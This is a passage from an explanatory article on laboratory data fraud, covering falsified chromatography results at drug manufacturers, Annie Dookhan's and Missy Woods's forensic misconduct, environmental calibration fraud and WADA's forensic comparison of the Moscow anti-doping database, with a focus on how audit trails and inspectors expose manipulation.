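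### From injection to reported result

Most of the cases involve chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample. Suppose an analyst wants to know how pure an active ingredient is. She weighs out 50 milligrams, dissolves it and puts some of the solution in a vial. The instrument injects a small, fixed volume into a stream of liquid or gas that carries it through a narrow column. Different substances take different times to get through, and a detector at the far end registers each one as a peak on a graph called a chromatogram. Software draws a baseline under each peak and measures the area between the two, a step called integration. It then compares the main peak with that of a reference standard, a very pure sample of the same drug:

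purity = (sample peak area / standard peak area) × (standard weight / sample weight)

If the analyst weighed out 50 milligrams each of the sample and the standard, and their peak areas are 940 and 1,000, the purity is 94 percent. With a limit of 95 percent, the batch fails.

The analyst could change this failing result to a passing one at the keyboard. Entering a sample weight of 47 milligrams instead of 50 would raise the result to 100 percent. Drawing the baseline slightly lower might increase the peak area from 940 to 960, which would give 96 percent. In a test for impurities, where extra peaks can cause a failure, she could set the software to ignore the part of the chromatogram where they appear.

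A complete audit trail would show every change to the data from a chromatography run. Under FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the log of a run should include the user's name, the date and time, the integration settings and the details of any recalculation, and the laboratory should document its reasons for recalculating. The software should save every injection when it ends, even if someone aborts it. A printed chromatogram can't replace the electronic file, because a reviewer can't redraw the baseline on paper to see how the result changes.

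### Repeating a test until it passes

Testing into compliance means repeating a test until it passes and reporting only the pass. Suppose a batch is slightly too weak, but measurement error lets it pass one test in five. An analyst who tests it up to five times has a 67 percent chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8⁵), and with up to ten tests the chance is 89 percent.

The simplest version is the trial injection, in which an analyst injects some of the batch sample before the official run to preview the result. The log shows an extra injection, often from a vial position that the official run doesn't use. Some laboratories kept these results apart from the official ones. DCAT's *FDA Posts Warning Letter for Hospira Facility in Italy* describes a server folder named "Test" that inspectors found at a Hospira plant. Analysts could delete data from the folder, and somebody had deleted files. The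 folder had no audit trail, so the firm couldn't establish what analysts had injected or who had deleted the results.

FDA's *Qinhuangdao Zizhu Pharmaceutical, Co* (2017) is a warning letter to a Chinese manufacturer. Such letters are public notices that list serious violations and demand corrections. Analysts at the company admitted setting the computer clock back and repeating analyses, which can make a repeat look like the original run. They had overwritten or deleted the first results, but the audit trail showed the clock changes.

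Analysts can also stop a run before it produces a bad result. Employees at a Fresenius plant in India did this nearly 250 times when they expected a failure, according to Pharma Excipients' *FDA Recap of Warning Letters, Import Alerts and Non-Compliances 2017*. A subtler method is to misuse a rule that lets laboratories discard a whole run if injections of the standard show that the instrument wasn't working properly. An analyst who dislikes the sample results can change the integration of the standards so that the run fails this check, and then start again. McDowall (2025), in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, advises reviewers to look for runs where standards and samples have different integration settings, since a laboratory should treat both the same way.

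### What the paper records at Able Laboratories left out

FDA often inspects a manufacturer before approving its drug. Able Laboratories, a generic-drug company in New Jersey, passed several of these pre-approval inspections. Inspectors at the time concentrated on paper records, and McDowall writes that Able's appeared adequate. In May 2005 a whistleblower prompted FDA to send inspectors back. The company's chromatography software had an audit trail that nobody could turn off, so this time they could compare the reported results with the ones still on the system. Their list of observations, issued by FDA (2005), includes these:

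| Test | Result on the system | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol tablet, share of drug released (at least 85% required) | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin tablets, drug content | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Prochlorperazine suppositories, unknown impurity (at most 0.2% allowed) | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| Propoxyphene painkiller, drug content at one point in the blender | 238.5% | 103.2% |

Analysts and supervisors had produced the passing results by switching vials, changing integration settings and entering different sample weights. For one batch of the painkiller, an analyst kept changing the weight until the drug content rose from 89.9 to 95.9 percent. Because the result is inversely proportional to the weight, entering a weight about 6 percent too low would have been enough. The notebook didn't contain the original weight. For another batch, someone had cut and pasted the headings of printed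 chromatograms so that the injections seemed to be in the right order.

Able also used selected results to get permission to do less testing. In March 2004 it asked FDA to let it stop checking whether the painkiller's ingredients were evenly mixed. In its application, Able left out the initial failing results for 12 batches, including the one with more than twice the intended dose at one point in the blender. FDA agreed six months later.

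Able Laboratories recalled all 3,184 batches of its products and was bankrupt by October 2005. Inspectors' observations are not a final finding, but criminal cases followed, and the vice president in charge of quality went to prison for 18 months. US Department of Justice prosecutors dated the conspiracy from about 1999, which would mean the fraud lasted about six years while the software was recording evidence of it. Able's quality staff didn't review the audit trail, and FDA's earlier inspectors had not relied on it.

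By 2007 FDA was giving inspectors special training in recognising manipulated data, according to R&D World's *Four CDS Compliance Lessons* (2007). The agency then rewrote its instructions for pre-approval inspections, reissuing them in 2010 with a data integrity audit as one of three objectives. US manufacturing regulations don't mention audit trails, but they require a second person to review original laboratory records. McDowall writes that since the Able case, FDA has interpreted this requirement to include the relevant audit trail entries.

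### A seventh injection and a log in Excel

Before testing samples, a laboratory injects the same standard several times to check that the instrument gives consistent readings. At the Chongqing Pharma Research Institute in China, the procedure for one product required six injections. FDA's *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd* (2017) reports that on 5 January 2016 the laboratory made seven, and that the audit trail showed someone had permanently deleted the last. An analyst told the inspector that the laboratory's practice was to make more injections than necessary and delete any undesirable ones.

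Deleting one reading can turn a failed instrument check into a pass. Suppose the first five peak areas are 100.0, 100.5, 99.5, 100.2 and 99.8, and the sixth is 106. The standard deviation is about 2.4 percent of the average, above a limit of 2 percent. If a seventh injection gives 100 and the analyst deletes the sixth, the figure falls to 0.3 percent. The instrument passes, although it has just produced a reading 6 percent too high and might do the same with a drug sample.

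The audit trail at Chongqing showed that someone had deleted an injection, but not what the reading had been. The analyst's statement makes it unlikely that the deletion was a clumsy attempt to correct a miscount. Inspectors also found that the laboratory had deleted entire sequences of injections and had repeated tests until it got acceptable results.

At Divi's Laboratories in India, the audit trail on some systems was enabled only the day before the inspection began in November 2016, according to FDA's *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II)* (2017). When inspectors asked for the logs of every chromatography system that the plant used to test drugs for the US market, the firm gave them Excel spreadsheets with highlighted cells, inconsistent date formats and no time stamps, instead of files exported directly from the software.

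Someone tidying up a genuine log could have added the highlighting and changed the date formats, so these features don't show that anyone removed entries. But an inspector can't reconstruct the order of events without time stamps, and the firm said, without a reasonable explanation, that it couldn't provide the originals. Inspectors also found at least one requested record shredded in the trash. FDA didn't have to work out what the missing logs contained, because limiting an inspection is enough under US law for the agency to treat a firm's drugs as adulterated.

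In impurity tests for two products, settings that remained on the system made the software ignore any peaks during four separate periods of the run. FDA found no scientific justification for these exclusions, though laboratories can have good reasons to exclude part of a chromatogram, such as the disturbance the solvent causes at the start. FDA accepted the firm's corrections nearly seven months after the warning letter, in *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II) MARCS-CMS 518434* (2017).

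### Are some trial injections legitimate?

Laboratories often defend trial injections as a way to equilibrate the instrument. A column that has stood idle needs a steady flow of liquid or gas before it gives stable readings, so the first injections may be unreliable. A laboratory that judged batches by these injections would sometimes reject good batches.

Ava, a manufacturer in Illinois, made this argument after an inspection in October 2025. FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) describes a gas chromatography test in which trial injections of a skin solution gave results outside the permitted range. The analyst repeated the injection, got a passing result and reported only that. Nobody investigated the failures, and the notebook had no record of how those samples were prepared. In a test of another product, both the trial and the repeat passed, and the analyst reported the better result. Ava's written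 procedure for gas chromatography required a trial injection and said that it was not part of the raw data.

FDA's guidance requires laboratories to keep and review all data, "including obvious errors and failing, passing, and suspect data". A laboratory may disregard a result only if it documents a sound scientific reason, and the result still stays in the record. The agency is stricter about trial injections, which it calls a violation even "under the guise of column conditioning" (quoted in Brennan, 2019, *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance*).

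FDA allows a laboratory to equilibrate an instrument but objects to using a sample of the batch it is about to test. An analyst can inject the reference standard instead. Its correct result is already known, so it shows whether the instrument is ready without revealing anything about the batch. The guidance also lets a laboratory use a well-characterised sample from a different batch, under a written procedure. Such a sample contains the product's inactive ingredients, which a pure standard lacks, so it may prepare the column more as the test samples would.

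Ava's conduct also weakened its defence. According to FDA, the firm generally reported trial injections when they passed and disregarded them when they were less favourable. It would have had no reason to do this if the injections had served only to check the instrument. Analysts also kept making trial injections after Ava removed them from its liquid chromatography procedure in 2022. FDA told the firm to have an outside reviewer examine every trial injection from the past five years and compare the first results with those it had used to release the drugs.

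### How an inspector reads the log

An inspector can find most of these practices by comparing the log with the laboratory's report. In the following invented example, the report lists six injections of the standard and one of the batch sample, and gives the sample's purity as 95.2 percent against a limit of 95 percent.

| Entry | Time | User | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 08:40 | lab | Injected vial 61, saved in folder "Test" |
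| 202–207 | 09:00–10:15 | lab | Injected the standard six times |
| 208 | 10:30 | lab | Injected vial 1 (batch sample) |
| 210 | 10:30 | lab | Injected vial 1 (batch sample) |
| 211 | 10:46 | lab | Calculated result: 93.8% |
| 212 | 10:52 | lab | Changed integration settings, new result: 95.2% |

The inspector starts by counting injections. The log lists nine and the report lists seven, so the laboratory has to explain why the report omits the injection from vial 61 and one of the two from vial 1.

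The inspector would next look for gaps in the numbering. Entry 209 is missing, and the injections on either side of it have the same recorded time, although the instrument couldn't have made both at once. Someone may have deleted the first result, set the clock back and run the sample again. But a crash could also have destroyed an entry, and a computer's clock can jump back when it synchronises with a network. The inspector would ask whether anyone recorded a fault that morning, and would also ask about entry 212, where a change of settings turned a fail into a pass within six minutes.

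The inspector then checks user rights. Every entry has the same user name, so the inspector can't tell from the log who changed the settings. Anyone with administrator rights may be able to delete files or reset the clock, so FDA says administrators should be independent of the people responsible for the data. At Ava, analysts shared a login for liquid chromatography and had administrator rights that let them modify and delete data.

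The last step is to compare the log with records outside the chromatography system. If vial 61 contained the batch sample, someone must have prepared it, so the notebook should have an entry and less of the sample should be left in the store. A printout from the balance can expose a changed weight, unless the analyst replaced the printout too. FDA also recommends numbered notebooks and forms, since a missing number is easy to notice. Able logged the notebooks it issued, but inspectors found large unexplained gaps in the numbering.

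Inspectors can sometimes find signs of manipulation by comparing two copies of the same record. Hebei Yuxing, a Chinese manufacturer, gave an inspector a chromatogram dated 30 August 2014 at 9:46:39 a.m. It later sent FDA a second chromatogram with the same analysis, instrument and time, but a different method file name. Chemjobber (2016), in *Warning Letter of the Week*, quotes FDA's account of the discrepancy. Processing one measurement twice can produce two chromatograms, but the laboratory should then have kept a record of both versions.

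### When the log is missing or incomplete

All this depends on a working audit trail, and FDA found that Qinhuangdao Zizhu had disabled it on seven of its liquid chromatography systems. RAPS's *FDA warns Indian testing firm, two device makers and a university lab* reports that the Shriram Institute, a contract laboratory in Delhi, enabled its audit trails only just before a 2019 inspection, although FDA had cited it for the same violation in 2016. Analysts with enough access can also delete the log. A warning letter quoted by Ofni Systems, a compliance-software company, describes an analyst who deleted more than seven months of audit trails from a gas chromatograph. In these cases inspectors can cite the firm for the missing log but may never learn what it would have contained, so a dishonest firm might prefer the citation to leaving the evidence in place.

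When people share a login, the audit trail still shows the changes but not who made them. R&D World reports that at Concord Laboratories, which received a warning letter in 2006, managers logged in with a common password and analysts kept working in the same session. An innocent analyst there therefore could not have used the log to clear their name.

A complete log is also of little use if nobody reviews it. Mylan had its audit trails switched on, but its quality staff didn't investigate entries with the message "deleted result set", according to PharmaCompass's *FDA cites data-integrity concerns at Mylan, product quality issues at Indoco*.

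Some frauds leave nothing unusual in the log. The entries look normal if an analyst puts a good sample in the vial labelled for a bad batch, as Able's staff sometimes did, or if a laboratory swaps blood samples. If an analyst runs the failing test on another instrument, the official instrument's log will contain only the pass.

An analyst may also report a result without running any test. A gap in the instrument's log is therefore suspicious if the log is reliable. At Ava, the audit trail of an infrared instrument showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the paper logbook listed drug tests on it during that period. Either someone wrote down tests that never took place or the software failed to record real ones. An analyst said the system often crashed, and FDA didn't determine which had happened. Retesting stored samples from those batches could show whether the drugs met their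 specifications, but not whether anyone had tested them that week.

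## Forensic and environmental analysts who skipped tests or deleted results

Crime laboratories identify drugs and DNA for the courts, and environmental laboratories measure pollutants in water and soil. An analyst at either kind of laboratory may not care how a particular test comes out, but can still gain from finishing more tests. Some analysts have saved time by dry-labbing, which means reporting a result without doing the test. Others have deleted results that would have required extra work.

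### Is there enough time for the tests?

An invented result takes almost no time, so a dry-labber can report more tests than anyone could perform. The throughput check looks for this. For each type of test, an examiner multiplies the number reported (n) by the minimum time per test (t), and adds up the results:

hours needed = n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …

Suppose an analyst reports testing 400 powders in a month, which take at least 20 minutes each, and 300 plant samples, which take at least 5. Those tests would take at least 158 hours. If she spent only 120 hours at the bench, she can't have done them all. Similarly, a machine that needs 30 minutes per run can't complete more than 48 runs a day.

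Like the GRIM test for impossible means, this check uses arithmetic rather than probability. If the minimum times are right, an impossible total proves that the record is wrong. But laboratories seldom know the minimum times, so managers tend to compare analysts with one another. That comparison gives much weaker evidence, because someone always has the highest output. The check also misses moderate cheating, since an analyst who skips one test in five and leaves early will still report a normal number of tests.

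### Annie Dookhan's numbers

Annie Dookhan began work as a chemist at the Hinton drug laboratory in Boston in November 2003. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (2014) compares her output with that of the next most productive chemist:

| Period | Samples analysed by Dookhan | Next most productive chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | About 3,640 a year |
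| 2005 | 8,777 | About 3,640 a year |
| January–June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

Her supervisor considered 150 to 350 samples a month acceptable. In her first two full years, Dookhan averaged about 700.

In June 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* that defendants have the right to question the chemists who test the evidence against them. Chemists had to spend much more time in court, and output fell throughout the laboratory, but Dookhan's soon recovered. In 2010 she spent 201.5 documented hours on court appearances. If she worked 240 days of 7.5 hours that year, she had about 1,600 hours left for the laboratory, or 15 minutes per sample. With the same hours, the next most productive chemist would have had about 29 minutes per sample.

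Those 15 minutes had to cover all her work on a sample, including weighing it, doing the preliminary tests and preparing a vial for a second chemist to confirm the result on another instrument. Dookhan also confirmed other chemists' results and reviewed quality-control records, so she must have averaged less than 15 minutes per sample.

The type of sample also matters, because chemists can identify marijuana fairly quickly, while powders such as heroin and cocaine take longer. One colleague completed 595 samples in a month, but 525 of them were marijuana. In March 2004 Dookhan reported 902, of which 384 were marijuana and 420 were powders. In a month of 165 working hours, Dookhan would have had 11 minutes per sample, compared with 17 for the colleague, even though Dookhan's mix was much harder to test.

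When two supervisors raised her output with their director in January 2010, they attributed it to her efficiency and willingness to work unpaid overtime. At the second chemist's pace of 29 minutes per sample, her work would have taken about 69 hours a week, including her time in court. Those hours were possible, and records of when she entered and left the building might have shown whether she worked them. One supervisor suggested moving a senior chemist into her room, but the director instead ordered an audit of one month of her paperwork.

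The audit found missing entries, but the supervisors considered them minor and didn't look at the underlying test data. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, one of the audited samples was a residue that Dookhan had identified as cocaine in a preliminary test. The first two confirmation runs found no cocaine, and the third produced a very strong peak. A supervisor who had read the instrument files would have had good reason to ask what happened to the vial between the second and third runs.

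### What colleagues saw at the bench

Dookhan's colleagues had reasons for suspicion besides her totals. One noticed that results from the confirmation instrument contradicted her preliminary results unusually often. He also saw several dozen open, unnumbered vials on her bench, although the laboratory's practice was to analyse one sample at a time. Working in batches can explain some of her speed, but it also makes it easy to mix samples up. When he found the same sample number on more than one vial, she immediately changed the numbers and said she remembered the right ones.

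In spring 2011 another chemist, Michael Lawler, began secretly checking how much reagent she used and how many microscope slides she threw away. The usual test for cocaine requires both, so his checks could have shown whether she was doing the tests. When he took his suspicions to the chemists' union, an official warned him that he might be defaming a colleague and damaging a young woman's career. Lawler stopped pursuing the matter.

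Dookhan's downfall began when she broke the rules for handling evidence. On 16 June 2011 an evidence officer was entering results into a database that should have filled in the chemist's name automatically. Dookhan's name didn't appear, because nobody had signed the samples out to her. This had happened several times before, and the evidence supervisor had blamed a computer glitch. This time the supervisor checked the logbook and the safe, and found that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without authorisation. A few days later someone filled in the blank lines in the logbook with the initials of an officer who had not been at work.

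Even then, managers maintained without checking that the test results were sound. They praised Dookhan as a hard worker and a good analyst, and let her finish the samples she already had. The laboratory didn't tell the district attorney about the 90 samples until February 2012, according to the Boston Bar Association.

The State Police took over the laboratory that summer and concluded that Dookhan could not have performed all the tests she had reported. When officers interviewed her, she admitted identifying some samples as drugs without testing them and contaminating others with known drugs before testing them. In November 2013 she pleaded guilty to 27 charges and received a prison sentence of three to five years. The inspector general's investigators found no evidence that any other chemist at the laboratory had tampered with samples or knowingly helped her.

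### What a retest can establish

The Boston Bar Association reports that many samples Dookhan had identified as cocaine had already turned out to be heroin when retested. But the laboratory had replaced its routine monthly retests with reviews of chemists' paperwork, so nobody systematically retested her samples.

After the laboratory closed, the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General began retesting about 2,000 samples. It chose samples that the laboratory had run more than once with inconsistent results, and it didn't tell prosecutors or defendants about all of them. A retest can expose a wrong identification, but it can't show whether Dookhan did the original test, because she could often have guessed correctly from a sample's appearance. It also can't show that a sample she contaminated originally had no cocaine, because any cocaine she added would still be there.

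A state review identified 40,323 people whose cases her work might have affected. In April 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions, after prosecutors said they would not or could not retry them. Neither figure is an estimate of how many results were false. Many of the samples probably contained the drugs she reported, but the state could no longer rely on her work to prove it.

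### DNA results with a missing number

Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) for 29 years and was one of its most respected DNA analysts. She usually ran the tests but then deleted or changed inconvenient results, which is falsification rather than dry-labbing (reporting results for tests that were never run).

Before producing a DNA profile, an analyst measures how much DNA a sample contains and how much of it is male. The instrument copies the DNA in repeated cycles and records the cycle at which the signal crosses a fixed threshold. Since the amount roughly doubles with each cycle, a sample that crosses at cycle 27 began with about eight times (2³) as much DNA as one that crosses at cycle 30. The software calculates the quantity of DNA from the cycle number and exports both to a spreadsheet.

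Some of Woods's spreadsheets listed a cycle number but no quantity. According to the CBI's *Internal Affairs Investigative Report* (Hassenstab, 2024), a DNA specialist confirmed with the manufacturer that the instrument can't produce one without the other. Someone must have removed the quantity after the export.

Many of the deletions concerned reagent blanks, which are tubes that contain the test chemicals but no sample, so any DNA in them indicates contamination. Blanks are contaminated at the laboratory a couple of times a month, and analysts then have to look for the source. Woods could make a contaminated blank look clean and skip that work by deleting the DNA quantity. Other deletions removed small amounts of male DNA from the results for samples taken from women. Her report would then state that there was no male DNA, when further testing might have produced a profile of the attacker.

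By November 2023 reviewers had found these patterns, among others:

| What Woods's records showed | Cases affected |
|---|---|
| Blanks with a cycle number but no quantity | 153 |
| An entire run left out of the case record and then repeated | 24 |
| Quantities in blanks lowered by orders of magnitude | 17 |
| Male DNA deleted and reported as absent | 8 |

The 153 cases in the first row came from only eight batches. All the cases in a batch share the same blanks, so a few deleted cells can cast doubt on many cases. Some of the 153 results may still be correct, since slight contamination of a blank may not have affected the samples, but nobody had investigated the contamination at the time.

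### Two warnings and an intern's question

In March 2014 a colleague reviewing one of Woods's batches noticed a cycle number without a quantity. She suspected that Woods had deleted the quantity to avoid further testing, but thought it could have been an accident. The head of the DNA section was told, Woods had to correct the data, and the laboratory opened no formal inquiry.

In July 2018 Woods asked another colleague to review a batch from a murder case by the end of the day. The reviewer noticed that quantities were missing for a blank, exported the original data from the instrument and found the missing values. Managers took Woods off casework. The head of the DNA section examined other batches and found nothing more, so managers treated the deletion as an isolated incident caused by stress. Woods was back on casework that November.

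According to Hassenstab, the 2018 review likely failed because it checked only the shared drive. One manager believed that Woods kept the correct data there and altered a copy before uploading it to the case files. Checking each case file would have taken much longer, because the 18 batches from that year covered at least 180 cases by his estimate. The reviewer who caught the deletion had suggested giving every reviewer a PDF exported directly from the instrument, but the laboratory didn't adopt the idea.

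An intern working on an unrelated project made the discovery that ended Woods's career. In September 2023 the intern was collecting old DNA measurements to find out how useful certain swabs from sexual assault cases were. She asked a supervisor why one of Woods's cases from 2018 had a cycle number for male DNA but no quantity. Reviewers searched for the same gap in Woods's other spreadsheets, then extended the search to cover 2008–2023. They also looked at other analysts' data and found no similar problems.

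A search for empty cells can't detect a quantity that someone has replaced with a smaller one, so the reviewers needed another copy of the data for comparison. The instruments' original data were available only from August 2019 onwards, because staff had deleted older data during maintenance. For some earlier cases, the reviewers compared case files with each other instead, because the same batch data often went into several files and Woods had sometimes altered one but left the correct values in another.

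Woods had also made her edits harder to trace. A colleague with administrator rights told investigators that she asked him once or twice a week to delete files from case records, usually by chat message instead of through the documented procedure. He deleted them without asking what was wrong, and thought at the time that she made more mistakes because she handled more cases.

In January 2024 the laboratory knew of 652 affected cases. Its completed review found 1,003, according to Forensic Magazine's *Over 1,000 Cases Impacted by Misconduct from Former CBI Forensic Scientist*, and Curtis (2026) gives a later figure of 1,045 in *The CO Forensics Expert Who Pleaded Guilty to Mishandling Data*. JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* reports that in more than 30 sexual assault cases, Woods told police there was no male DNA although the samples needed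 more analysis.

Her lawyer said in a statement quoted in The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2024) that she had never created or falsely reported a match that incriminated anyone. The deletions described above are consistent with that, but she could still have harmed a defendant if she removed traces of another man's DNA or hid contamination that his lawyer could have questioned. Colorado set aside $7.5 million to have an outside laboratory retest about 3,000 samples and to review convictions. Retesting is more informative here than in Dookhan's case because the number was deleted but the male DNA may still be in the sample.

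Woods pleaded guilty on 23 June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant, for conduct between 2008 and 2023 (First Judicial District Attorney's Office, *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty*, 2026). On 8 September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. According to AP's *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), a court has vacated at least one murder conviction because of her misconduct. The defendant, Michael Clark, left prison in 2025, and prosecutors said they would retry him.

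### Clocks and calibration in environmental laboratories

Time limits give analysts at environmental laboratories another reason to cheat. Under several EPA methods for organic pollutants, an analyst must check that the instrument is working properly, and then has 12 hours to run samples before repeating the check. If a run starts later than that, the analyst should redo the check and run the sample again. A dishonest analyst can instead set the computer's clock back so that the late run appears to fall within the limit. Samples also expire, because some pollutants evaporate or break down in storage, and an analyst can hide a missed deadline the same way.

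The throughput check works well here because the limit is how fast a machine can run. If each run takes 30 minutes, an instrument can complete about 24 runs in a 12-hour window. Three might be checks and blanks, which leaves 21 for samples. A laboratory that reports 28 samples from one instrument in that window has reported at least seven too many. It may have run the extra samples late and changed the clock, used another instrument, or not run them at all.

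Analysts can also falsify the calibration. Suppose a standard contains 50 units of a pollutant, the instrument reads 62, and the method allows an error of 20 percent. The reading is 24 percent too high, so the analyst should recalibrate the instrument. If she instead redraws the baseline to cut 5 percent off the peak, the reading drops to 58.9, which is within the limit. She can then report a whole day's samples from an instrument that reads too high. Unless she also cuts the samples' peaks, their results will be too high, so this kind of fraud can make pollution look worse than it is. An inspector can detect it by redrawing the baselines in the original files, as with a drug manufacturer's chromatograms.

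In 2001 an Intertek laboratory in Richardson, Texas, was fined $9 million after pleading guilty in a case about manipulated calibrations. The laboratory had tested samples from hazardous waste sites. It ran real samples on its instruments, so counting its tests would not have revealed the manipulation.

The most direct check for outright dry-labbing is to match every reported result with an instrument file. A result without a file is suspicious, though a laboratory can lose files through a disk failure or routine deletion, as the CBI did. An analyst can also copy one sample's file and rename it for another, so having a file doesn't prove that the sample was tested.

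### When high output is innocent

A former manager recalled that Woods produced about twice as much as the next most productive analyst. She regularly worked up to 40 hours of overtime in four weeks, which would add about a quarter to a normal schedule. Adjusted for that overtime, she was still about 60 percent faster per hour (2/1.25 = 1.6). Experience and an efficient routine might explain the difference, and her managers had no standard time per case that would have shown her pace to be impossible.

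Honest analysts can report high numbers for other reasons. They may get easier samples, prepare many at once, use automated equipment or have assistants. The count may also be inflated. Of the 617 samples credited to Dookhan in December 2009, 87 had the entry "not tested", which chemists used when, for example, a case had already ended. That still left 530, far above the usual range. An examiner should account for these factors before accusing anyone, and should treat a high total only as a reason to investigate unless it exceeds what is physically possible.

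In both laboratories, managers had the totals for years but saw high output as a merit. One of Woods's colleagues told investigators that the CBI gave better performance ratings to analysts who completed more cases. Colleagues noticed the problems first because they saw how the work was done, but they didn't always pass on what they knew. The analyst who had found the missing quantity in 2014 left it out of a list of concerns she gave managers in 2016 because she wasn't sure it had been deliberate. Another avoided reviewing Woods's work, which left more of it to people who trusted her.

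Hinton's managers could have followed up on Dookhan's totals by having someone else retest a random selection of her samples. If 5 percent of her identifications were wrong, 20 retests would have had a 64 percent chance of catching at least one error, and 60 retests a 95 percent chance. But a chemist who guesses well can pass a retest without having tested anything. Lawler's idea of checking the slides could have caught that, because every genuine cocaine test should have left a slide in the bin.

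## Comparing two copies of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's database

Reviewers in Colorado could check only some of Woods's spreadsheets against the instruments' original data, because staff had deleted the older files. When the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees the rules against doping in sport, investigated Russia's only accredited anti-doping laboratory, in Moscow, it could compare two copies of the laboratory's database. A whistleblower had given WADA one copy more than a year before Russian authorities let the agency make its own. The copies differed, and the laboratory's disks held traces of how and when someone had changed the records.

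### How WADA came to hold two copies

A laboratory information management system (LIMS) tracks each sample through the laboratory and stores the results. In Moscow, separate tables recorded the initial screening, any suspected banned substances and the confirmation tests. Another table logged entries in the database, and staff could send each other messages through the system.

In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, told The New York Times that Russia had been hiding its athletes' positive tests. WADA appointed the law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. The Court of Arbitration for Sport settled a later dispute over the data in December 2020, and its award, *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, summarises the method McLaren described. When a first test suggested doping, a go-between found out whose sample it was, and the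 deputy sports minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If the order was "save", the laboratory stopped testing the sample, reported it to WADA as negative, and then falsified the result in its laboratory information management system (LIMS).

The copy WADA obtained on 30 October 2017 covered January 2012 to August 2015 and still contained positive first tests that the laboratory had neither confirmed nor reported. A positive first test does not prove doping, so WADA also wanted the instrument files and the stored urine. Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal police agency, had sealed the laboratory for a criminal case, and officials refused access.

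In September 2018 WADA reinstated the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA receive an authentic copy of the data by the end of the year. A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but left without the data, because the two sides couldn't agree on the terms. A second team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019.

### Matching 63,279 samples

The 2019 material contained more than 1.5 million files. According to The Moscow Times' *WADA to Begin Assessing Russian Doping Data* (2019), investigators rebuilt the laboratory's computer systems in virtual form to pair the different kinds of data. They then compared every record of every sample in the whistleblower's copy with its counterpart in the 2019 copy.

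According to *CAS 2024/A/10388*, a later Court of Arbitration for Sport award in an athlete's case, 245 out of 63,279 samples had different data in the two copies, and another 328 were missing from the 2019 copy. Together these made up less than 1 percent of the total, so if WADA had checked only 100 samples at random, it would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding none of them.

Hundreds of presumptive positive findings were in the whistleblower's copy but not in the 2019 copy, according to WADA (2019). One of the 245 samples came from Ilia Frolov, a Russian modern pentathlete, in August 2014. Six tables of data about it were identical in both copies, but the table of suspected substances listed three anabolic steroids in the whistleblower's copy and none of them in the 2019 copy.

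These differences could have been honest corrections, or someone could have added false findings to the earlier copy. The investigators therefore compared the whistleblower's copy with records held elsewhere, including the results the laboratory had reported to WADA, the emails McLaren had collected, and the laboratory's scores in WADA's quality tests. They also found evidence on the Moscow disks that the missing entries for Frolov's sample had once been in the laboratory's system.

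The instrument files could in principle have settled each case, because an analyst can recalculate the result from them. WADA reported that someone had deleted or altered the raw data and PDF files behind the missing findings. RUSADA disputes this in its comments on the 2020 award, arguing that the raw data, which the instruments generate automatically, are the key evidence and that WADA's experts found no trace of manipulation in them.

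The award gives RUSADA's argument some support. The files from 2012 to 2015 that it lists as deleted in early January 2019 include 9,298 sequence files and 500 PDFs but only one raw data file. However, a sequence file normally lists the samples in an instrument's run, so without it an examiner may have trouble matching raw files to athletes.

### Traces on the disks

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and examiners can often recover them by searching the unused space, a technique called carving. WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne examined the disks and logs and reconstructed these events:

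| Date | What someone did |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Set the LIMS clock back to November 2015 and created and deleted files; deleted at least 450 database backups; overwrote the main disk's free space with zeros; set the clock to August 2015 and reformatted the second disk |
| 1–9 January 2019 | Deleted 19,982 files and folders from the LIMS server and the instruments' computers |
| 8 January | Set the clock back to May 2015, replaced the database with an earlier version, deleted 632 database files and backdated others |
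| 9 January | Deleted the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 10 January | Deleted 101 sequence files and 137 PDFs |
| 16 January | Set another server's clock back to August 2015, reformatted one of its disks and overwrote the free space on another with zeros |

WADA's first team travelled to Moscow on the first of these dates, and the second team was already copying data on the last two.

Setting the clock back made the replacement database look as if it had been in place since May 2015. Afterwards someone tried to return the clock to 8 January 2019 but swapped the day and month, setting it to 1 August 2019. Any file saved before the mistake was corrected would have been dated almost seven months in the future.

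Overwriting free space with zeros is more destructive than deletion because it also removes deleted data that file carving might recover. Someone then deleted the logged commands and the record of how many zeros the computer had written and how long it had taken.

Even so, the experts recovered database backups from 6 and 9 January 2019, which they could compare without relying on the whistleblower. Between those dates, the recorded ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone in a 2013 athletics sample dropped to a level that wouldn't arouse suspicion. The later backup also lacked the finding and confirmation of the banned diuretic furosemide in a skater's sample, and the confirmation of a suspicious testosterone ratio in a curler's.

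WADA concluded that someone had removed some of the findings earlier, in 2016 or 2017, after Rodchenkov went public.

### Messages planted to blame the former director

The investigators also compared the messages in the two copies. According to AP, someone had gone through 11,227 of them and deleted 25. The 2019 copy also had ten messages that weren't in the whistleblower's copy, and three with different content.

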